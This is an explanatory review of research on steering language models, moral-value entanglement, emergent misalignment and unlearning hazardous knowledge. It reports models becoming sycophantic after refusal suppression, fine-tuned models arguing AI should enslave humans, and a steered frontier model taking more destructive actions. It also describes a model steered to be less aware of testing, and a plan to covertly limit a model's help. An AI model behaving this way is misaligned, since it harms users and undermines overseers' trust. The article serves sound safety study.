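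|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | |
| Refusal | | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The signed breakdown matters most for epistemic integrity in the first column, where most of the 6.6-point change was an improvement. Without the signs, it could be mistaken for serious damage.

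Even steering that aimed to make the models safer did more harm than good to their other safety behaviours. Steering a model to refuse less, which itself makes the model less safe, accounts for about 72% of the squared entanglement summed over the table's cells, but the harmful share of the rest is still about 78%. Part of the imbalance may come from high starting scores, since a model that already scores 95% can lose far more than it can gain.

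### Which behaviours change most

Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, and the worst single result was a 76% drop. Suppressing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations.

The smaller social effects are less certain because each social test has only about 110 prompts. If steering changed the verdict on a random 10% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the score would typically move by 3 points. Chance could therefore explain much of the roughly 4-point changes from steering against hallucination and bias, but not the 12.9-point change from suppressing refusal. GPT-4o judged these answers, and it agrees only moderately well with human judges on this benchmark, so Siu and colleagues treat the results as trends.

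The moral judgement test had 750 questions, so the larger changes in its results are harder to dismiss. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse at moral questions and more explicitly biased, but had a negligible effect on both in Qwen. Two of the methods that steered Llama towards better moral answers also raised both kinds of bias.

Steering against intrinsic hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so a developer who tested only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The shifts may not match what a user would see. Across the steering experiments, Llama gave neither of the two permitted answers to about two thirds of the political questions, and Gemma did so for about a third. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, even when the model would have written something else.

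Steering hardly changed reasoning performance, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. This suggests little harm on short questions, but the models had to answer immediately, so the tests could not detect damage to longer chains of reasoning. On a further 180 multiple-choice questions about long documents, no score changed by more than 6.1 points. However, unsteered Llama answered only 26.1% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this test could detect little loss of ability in that model.

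Other steering methods can damage reasoning. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified a feature in Phi-3 Mini to make the model safer. The model then refused more harmless requests and became worse at factual recall and reasoning.

Steering one behaviour can also change unrelated ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) in which steering vectors for writing insecure code also led a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

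### Why two methods can have different side effects

Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama against extrinsic hallucination. The one based on principal component analysis (PCA) reduced intrinsic hallucination, while contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses a difference of means, made it worse.

Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is its effect on the target behaviour and its second is its effect on another behaviour. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) change the target equally, but the first raises the other behaviour and the second lowers it. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they would look quite similar. Many vectors can produce the same intended effect, and a method that selects only for that effect won't necessarily find the one with the fewest side effects.

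Layer and strength probably don't explain the contrast in Llama, because the two methods used vectors of the same length, with the same multiplier, only two layers apart. The methods differed more in how they found and applied the vectors. CAA used multiple-choice prompts, and its vector contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of examples. PCA used the datasets' ordinary prompts and took the direction in which activations varied most, which could partly reflect topic or wording. CAA changed activations only at tokens after the user's instruction, whereas PCA changed them at every token.

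Siu and colleagues consider explanations of this kind, but their data cannot distinguish between them. If a single explanation were correct, they would expect the same methods to do best on every behaviour, but the best methods varied. The effects can differ even between types of bias. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias.

Reversing a concept moves each activation twice as far as erasing it does, so the mean squared change is four times as large. This ratio holds even when the least disruptive linear reversal, derived by Gaintseva and colleagues, is compared with the erasure method LEACE. A developer who only needs a model to stop flattering users may therefore do less damage by removing the tendency than by reversing it.

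### Is superposition the cause?

Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition causes the side effects. On this account, side effects differ between models because each model arranges its overlapping features differently. They consider this the simplest explanation that fits their results, but say they have not proven it. To prove it, researchers would need to isolate the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and show that the steering vector contains them.

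The fit between the hypothesis and the results is weak evidence, because many other explanations could also account for the differences between models and methods. The size and structure of side effects provide a better test. If unrelated behaviours overlap only because space is limited, most side effects should be small and scattered.

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours and found that steering had large, organised side effects. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, a contrast between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the side-effect matrix. In text from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10%. Steering therefore seems to link behaviours that otherwise vary much more independently.

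The side effects are too organised for a shortage of dimensions to explain well. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also attributes steering side effects to superposition, but notes that concepts may share dimensions because they are related. The layers after the intervention may also create links between concepts that aren't in the steering vector, which would help explain why side effects are often asymmetric.

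Crowding could still account for some side effects. When Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern, about half of the significant effects they had found remained largely unchanged.

### Rejecting interventions that change ordinary outputs

One way to limit side effects is to reject any intervention that changes the model's ordinary outputs too much. Siu and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the probability of each possible next token before steering and *Q* its probability afterwards, then:

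KL = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

Suppose a model originally answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. If steering changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.116.

For each method, the researchers tried a range of layers and, where the method allowed it, strengths. They discarded any setting with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions and chose the most effective of the rest. Without this filter, steering was more effective on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

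Every side effect in the table above occurred even with the filter in place. One reason is that ordinary instructions rarely test sycophancy or moral judgement. Another is that the filter averages divergence across prompts. If steering caused a divergence of 1.5 on 5% of prompts and 0.02 on the rest, the average would be 0.094 and the setting would pass. The filter also compares only the first token of each answer, so it can miss later changes.

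It can be too strict as well. For one combination of model and method, no setting passed.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours on unfamiliar kinds of input. A KL filter on ordinary instructions mainly checks the first. A developer could add prompts about the behaviours most at risk, but would have to identify those behaviours in advance.

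### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering applies the same vector, but only to some prompts. The version in *SteeringSafety* computes the cosine between the prompt's activation and a condition vector, and steers only if the cosine is on the required side of a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using examples of prompts that should and should not trigger steering.

This version, run without the KL filter, generally matched or improved on the intended effects of unfiltered steering of every prompt, with less entanglement. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only minor entanglement.

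Gating worked badly for bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the bias prompts and ordinary instructions, which made the gate open when it should have stayed closed. Factual questions pose a similar problem. The gates for extrinsic hallucination had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of target prompts that open the gate with the share of openings that are correct. A gate that always opened would score about 0.70 on the study's validation sets of 200 factual questions and 171 ordinary instructions, so the worst gate may have been barely selective.

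Even with a gate, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it comply with harmful requests more often, show more explicit bias and do worse on moral questions. The gate must have opened for some of the prompts in these other tests, because the answers would otherwise have stayed the same.

The benchmark may also overstate the benefits of conditional steering, because each dataset mostly tests one behaviour. A gate can then reduce measured entanglement just by recognising the type of question. In a real conversation, a user may need an answer that is both accurate and free of flattery. If the gate opens for that question, the vector has all its usual side effects. *GAPS* (2026) tries to address this by also selecting which activation dimensions to steer at each step of the text. This should help only if the intended and unintended effects use different dimensions.

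Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to limit how much its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier language models, using steering vectors among other methods and without telling the user. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of coding work. This expectation concerns how rarely the safeguard would apply and leaves open what else would change when it did. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

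### Steering during training, and prompting

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* found that steering against a bad trait after training removed the trait but made the model less intelligent. The researchers also steered towards the trait during training, to make the model less likely to acquire it from the data. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, this caused little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU would not detect most of the social and moral side effects described above.

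A developer may get the intended change by asking for it in the prompt instead of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Stronger intended effects generally came with more side effects, although weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Some steering methods expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but none had a clearly better trade-off when the comparison included a broad range of side effects.

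### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that steering still moved the intended concept in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Side effects are therefore a practical concern at that size too, but the result doesn't indicate how large they are.

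Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is the most detailed study a laboratory has made of its own commercial model. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy, but more extreme strengths reduced it sharply.

Within that apparently safe range, the model's behaviour still changed in unexpected ways. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. General knowledge scores were therefore a poor warning sign for changes in values, as reasoning scores were in the smaller models.

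Some broad effects were useful. In Anthropic's study, turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias tested, with little loss of accuracy. Under the entanglement formula, most of these improvements would count as side effects if the developer had aimed to reduce only one kind of bias. The study tested only 29 of millions of features and used multiple-choice questions. In a limited comparison, prompting was about as specific as feature steering.

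Newer evidence, from safety assessments of particular models, is less systematic. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware that it was being tested. Misaligned responses sometimes became more common. This could be a side effect of the steering vector, or it could show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the two explanations have very different implications for safety. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

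*Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering this frontier model towards peaceful or relaxed emotional states made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, so a developer who chose the calmer vector because it sounded safer would have made the model more dangerous.

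## How moral value is mixed with other judgements

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate, and found that many do not. Some models rated a correct sentence as less grammatical if it described cruelty, or an object as less valuable if it appeared near a crime. Steering such a model's moral judgement could therefore change judgements unrelated to morality.

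### Varying morality independently of grammar and price

Cho and colleagues started with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences whose moral content and grammar varied independently. For another 68 sentences, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse wears a watch whose price ranges from $25 to tens of thousands of dollars.

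On average, 41 people rated each sentence in the first set for morality and another 41 rated it for grammar. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), as were morality and retail price in the second set (0.05).

The models rated the same sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, which people had given 8.22. The table shows correlations for seven of the more than 30 models:

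| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings and actual price (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
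| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings explained 53% of the variation in its price ratings, while the actual price explained 9%. Morality affected grammar ratings mainly in open models, although GPT-3.5, an older closed model, had a correlation of 0.56. It affected price ratings in open models and some small closed ones. The largest closed models and some open ones, such as GPT-OSS 120B, showed almost no effect on either rating. Across all the models, size did not predict the effect, but models from the same family tended to be similar.

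The effect also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When Cho and colleagues asked the affected models to reason step by step first, morality no longer correlated significantly with grammar ratings in any of 11 models, and it still correlated significantly with price ratings in only 4 of 19.

Adding a definition of economic value that excluded moral connotations left 5 of the 19 price correlations significant. Some of the price effect may therefore come from ambiguity in the original prompt, which asked for "value" on a scale from −10 to 10. That scale suits good and bad better than cheap and expensive. Adding worked examples to the prompt strengthened the grammar effect in 10 of the 11 models, raising the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B from 0.48 to 0.72.

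### The same pattern in the activations

Cho and colleagues defined the moral direction as the difference between the means of 48 virtuous actions and 48 harmful ones. They found directions for grammar and price in the same way, then projected the test sentences onto all three.

The moral and grammatical projections had a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, where the effect was largest. The highest correlations between the moral and price projections were 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral-Small 24B.

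These figures come from the layers with the highest correlations. In the middle layers, the correlation between moral and price projections was strongly negative, reaching −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B, even though the same model's ratings had a positive correlation of 0.73. A projection at a single layer can therefore give the wrong sign for the effect on behaviour.

The distortion is asymmetric. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings, but only at 0.06 with human grammar ratings and 0.00 with price. At layer 21, its moral projections did not vary significantly with grammar, but its grammatical projections varied with moral content at least as much as with grammar.

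Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgement more than other judgements. The sentences may also contribute to the asymmetry because they pair extreme acts with incidental objects. For example, the price of a watch has little bearing on how moral it is to donate a kidney.

### Flipping the moral direction

To test for causal entanglement, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Grammar ratings also became more accurate, and the other two models showed similar improvements. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change significantly.

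However, the intervention did not remove the moral direction. Ordinary ablation failed to change moral ratings reliably, so the researchers subtracted the moral component twice:

*x′* = *x* − 2(*d* · *x*)*d*

Here *d* is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. If an activation has a moral readout of 3, ordinary ablation changes the readout to 0, and "double ablation" changes it to −3. Double ablation keeps the moral information but reverses its sign, so a new linear probe could read it as well as before.

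Cho and colleagues are not certain why ordinary ablation failed, but suggest that the models may represent morality redundantly, in which case flipping could help. Suppose morality adds 2 units to a price rating, 1 through the measured direction and 1 by another route. Ordinary ablation leaves 1 unit of bias. Flipping turns the first unit into −1, which cancels the second. If the whole bias came through the measured direction, ordinary ablation would remove it and flipping would only reverse it.

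On this account, the improvement comes from cancelling one moral signal with another, which works only if the two happen to be about equal. The experiment is good evidence that the moral direction affects price judgements, but much weaker evidence that a developer can cleanly suppress its influence. In Qwen2.5 7B, flipping also reduced the correlation between the model's moral judgements and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68, a large loss in exchange for more accurate prices.

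### Could something other than morality explain it?

Brand familiarity, rarity and sentiment might all produce similar correlations, and Cho and colleagues tested each of them.

The expensive items that defined the price direction were often famous brands, but brand names are an unlikely cause of the correlation between moral and price projections. Replacing them with generic descriptions, such as "famous painting" for a Banksy, raised the average correlation across three models from 0.30 to 0.71. In Gemma-2 9B, it rose from 0.15 to 0.95. These increases also show how much the result depends on the examples that define a direction.

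Rarity did not fully explain the correlation between moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B, though descriptions of atrocities and ungrammatical sentences might both be unusual in the training text. The probability of a sentence had little relation to its moral rating. The correlation between the two ratings was still 0.49 after adjusting for probability, and 0.40 on sentences chosen so that their probability did not vary with grammar.

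Wrongdoing is usually unpleasant, so to test the effect of pleasantness separately, the researchers wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events, such as the first warm day after winter or finding a dead rat. Pleasantness significantly affected grammar ratings in only 1 of 11 models, but it affected price ratings in 8 of 19. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with price was 0.85 for pleasantness, higher than the 0.73 for morality.

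Sentiment could therefore explain much of the effect in the model with the best-known price result. In a further test, the researchers added pleasant details to stories of wrongdoing and unpleasant details to stories of good deeds. After they adjusted for sentiment, the correlation between morality and price in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.46. Claude Opus 4.8, not people, rated the sentiment, and any errors in its ratings would make the adjustment incomplete. Morality and sentiment probably both affect this model's price ratings. The moral direction probably contains both too, since it contrasts heroism with atrocities.

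Pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions also had correlated moral, grammatical and price projections, so safety training is not the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text lead models to store different kinds of value together, and that later training for approved answers reinforces this. The later training can change the correlations substantially. In one layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation between moral and price projections differed by 1.31 between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so its sign must have changed.

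### How narrow training can change values broadly

If a model stores different kinds of value together, training it to behave badly in one area might make it worse in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, observed such a spread, which they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before. Some answers recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

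Cho and colleagues suspect that this and value entanglement have the same cause. They hypothesize that harmful fine-tuning shifts or reverses a value direction that many judgements already share, so the change spreads to all of them. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues counts against the simple idea that a single direction for "good" covers both technical quality and morality. When the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, the same flawed answers did not produce similar misalignment. A shared direction should have shifted whether or not the user asked for insecure code. The spread of misalignment seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

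#### Evidence for shared directions

Betley and colleagues review work by several groups showing that steering along certain directions or features can increase or reduce emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used one model's direction to suppress misalignment in another, according to Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

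Haseeb and Tahir also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001.

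They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though the test used only nine prompts and some misalignment remained. The overlap between copies is harder to interpret because all three started from the same model, and the researchers defined their directions using the same pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written. The shared heads may partly reflect the style of those answers.

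#### Rival explanations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss explanations that do not require a shared value direction.

Fine-tuning may misalign a model by making it forget its safety training. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones. Training on good answers should not reverse a value direction, so this result fits forgetting better. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned a pretrained model that had no safety training to forget. Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question, and found that the harmlessness scores had an average correlation of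 only about 0.3.

A model may instead infer what kind of character would give the training answers, and then act like that character in every context. This explanation fits the evidence that intention matters. It is also compatible with shared directions, because the direction that carries the change could be a "toxic persona" feature.

The model may also represent the training and test prompts similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations for each prompt, and could largely reconstruct the shifts for test prompts from those for training prompts. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted in more similar ways. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer. This result fits Betley and colleagues' observation that models trained on insecure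 code gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in a code format.

Finally, the broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence for this from Soligo and colleagues (2026). They also tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, but no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the training data equally well.

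These explanations can all be partly right. The most useful finding for a developer may be that activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. This modest forecast of where damage will occur does not depend on which explanation is correct.

### Does overlap predict how far the damage spreads?

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether overlap between safety concepts predicts how damage spreads. They made two models refuse less in one area and measured refusals in seven areas, including cybersecurity, bias, privacy and a general safety category.

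Reducing refusals in the general safety category also weakened refusals in most other categories. In the Mistral model, refusals of biased requests fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. The cybersecurity intervention had a narrower effect, mainly reducing general safety refusals, from 94% to 64%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so they again did not reveal these side effects.

Before these interventions, the researchers computed a direction for each of the two target concepts and measured its cosine similarity with activations for the other areas. In the Mistral model, the general safety direction was similar to all the other areas, while the cybersecurity direction was most similar to general safety. These similarities matched the pattern of damage from the interventions.

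This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it compares only two interventions and uses similarities from one early layer. A general safety category is also likely to overlap with everything because its prompts cover many kinds of harm. As in the earlier ablation experiments, the interventions may also have weakened a general tendency to refuse.

Training on examples of proper refusals from the affected areas repaired some of the damage. In the Mistral model, cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, but refusals of biased requests rose only to 56.5%.

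### Adjusting one value alone

When developers shift a model towards one value, some change in its other values is appropriate. Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard theory in psychology, holds that people who care more about power tend to care more about achievement and less about everyone's welfare (universalism). *Value Portrait* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-4o, where a shift towards power raised achievement by 0.49 and lowered universalism by 1.10. A developer who required every other value to stay fixed would be asking for a combination that is unusual in people.

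The steering method affects whether the other values change in this orderly way. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared two families of methods that were about equally accurate at changing the target value. One changed related values as the theory predicts, while the other, which focused on particular behaviours, changed them unpredictably.

Average scores can hide these changes too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measured models' support for several moral foundations, such as care and respect for authority. The average score for authority was −0.03 both before and after misaligned fine-tuning. But models fine-tuned on trivia scored −0.11 and those fine-tuned on code scored 0.05, so opposite shifts had probably cancelled out.

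The value entanglement results also suggest that developers should not try to correct biased price judgements by weakening a model's sense of morality, and Cho and colleagues warn against it. Asking the model to reason before it answers seems safer, because this removed the bias in most of the affected models without changing any values.

### When entanglement helps

The links that spread bad behaviour may also spread good behaviour. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) markedly reduced emergent misalignment by further training on a small number of harmless examples, even when the examples came from a different narrow domain. In the moral foundations experiment, the average score over all foundations moved from −0.32 to 0.00 after misaligned fine-tuning, then moved back to −0.24 after realignment.

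Developers cannot write training examples for every situation, so safety training has to generalise. If a model stored honesty about medicine separately from honesty about money, training it on harmful financial advice might not affect its medical advice, but developers would also have to teach it honesty separately in each subject. Separation therefore seems more useful for dangerous knowledge than for values.

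The evidence that good training generalises is still limited. In these experiments, good training mostly restored behaviour the models had shown before the harmful fine-tuning, which may be much easier than teaching them a value they never had.

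## Removing dangerous knowledge and the damage to nearby knowledge

Unlearning can lower a model's score on questions about hazardous biology nearly to chance, with little effect on its general test scores. Most of the damage is to related subjects such as virology, which general tests barely cover. Some of this damage comes from the unlearning method and some from how the model stores its knowledge. The rest is unavoidable because some harmless facts imply the dangerous ones.

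### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method that later work still uses as a baseline. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains several thousand four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

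The method is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes the model to reduce two losses, both computed from the activations at one layer:

*L*_forget = average of |*h′* − *cu*|² over the tokens of the forget set

*L*_retain = average of |*h′* − *h*|² over the tokens of the retain set

*L* = *L*_forget + *αL*_retain

Here *h* is the original model's activation and *h′* is the activation in the model being trained. The vector *u* is a random unit vector fixed throughout training, *c* sets the length of the target, and *α* weights the retain loss. The forget loss moves activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target, while the retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text near their original values. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues computed the losses at layer 7 with *c* = 6.5 and *α* = 1,200, and updated weights only in that layer and the two before it.

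An earlier version of RMU steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Its developers then found that the direction didn't matter. The method worked because it increased the norm of the activations, which left later layers unable to process them. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text without first identifying which features carry the hazardous knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for this.

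Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge can also harm related knowledge, as the arithmetic of a single layer shows. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and training has to shift the output for a forget input *f* by a vector *v*. If *f* has length 1, the smallest change to the matrix that does this is *vfᵀ*. The same change shifts the output for a retained input *r* by *v*(*f* · *r*). If *r* also has length 1 and its cosine with *f* is 0.3, the retained output moves 30% as far as the forget output.

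The retain loss can correct such shifts, but only for text like that in the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for the retain set but used general Wikipedia articles instead, which left knowledge of ordinary virology with little protection. They chose Wikipedia because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Training on similar material risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again.

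### What happened to neighbouring subjects

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU in two of the three models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Mixtral-8x7B before | Mixtral-8x7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 75.3 | 30.7 | 74.8 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 49.7 | 29.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
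| College biology | 88.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Virology | 57.2 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 |
| College computer science | 63.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Computer security | 84.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |

After RMU, Yi-34B answered MMLU's virology questions no better than chance, although its overall MMLU score fell by only 2 points. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, a loss of 35 points in one subject would lower the average by only 0.6. Li and colleagues had meant to remove expert-level virology, but these questions are introductory, so they concluded that RMU unlearns too much.

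RMU still did much better than the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B. The older method that removed the most hazardous biology knowledge lowered the hazardous biology score only from 63.7% to 43.8%, and the MMLU score fell by 7 points. RMU lowered the hazardous biology score to 31.2%, and the MMLU score fell by 1 point.

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B, and the damage to a related subject depended on the pair. Unlearning international and professional law reduced the score on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%, while unlearning economics reduced the score on econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%. The model lost about three quarters of its score above the 25% expected from guessing in jurisprudence, and about a fifth in econometrics. The model may store law and jurisprudence more similarly than economics and econometrics, but the law and jurisprudence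 questions may also draw on more of the same facts.

### Methods and scores in 2026

Newer methods try to protect retained knowledge directly. Null-space methods, for example, allow only weight changes that leave the outputs for retained inputs unchanged. In the single-layer example, they split the forget input *f* into a part within the space of the retained inputs and a remainder *n* at right angles to that space. The change *vnᵀ*/|*n*|² shifts the output for *f* by *v* and doesn't affect the outputs for the retained inputs. If *f* has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with a single retained input, *n* has length 0.8, and the weight change must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large as it would be without the constraint. If *f* lies within the space of the retained inputs, *n* is zero and no such change exists.

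*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports little damage with a method of this kind. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% and on adjacent MMLU subjects from 64.9% to 63.9%. When the target was cybersecurity, the score on adjacent subjects fell by 3 points. The method trains the model to give a safe response chosen in advance, so some of the hazardous knowledge may remain in the weights.

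In the same comparison, RMU scored 23% on MMLU, far worse than in 2024. This probably exaggerates the progress since then. RMU and simple gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, had identical scores on all three cybersecurity measures, as would happen if both models were broken and answered every question with the same letter. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which also uses a null-space method, found a smaller advantage over RMU. On two models, its method had lower hazard scores and slightly higher MMLU scores.

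Another approach, a form of steering, redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by 0.85 points. RMU had lowered the same model's cybersecurity score to 28.2% and its MMLU score by 1 point, so these two results have barely improved in two years. Much of this work still uses models with about 7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the most capable models of 2026.

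A lower score on WMDP is not always better. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 questions and answer these 20 as well as before. For a model that starts at 58%, the ideal score is (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives about 28%. If the model originally knew all the harmless answers, the ideal would be 37%. Scores of 26% to 28% may therefore reflect some loss of harmless knowledge.

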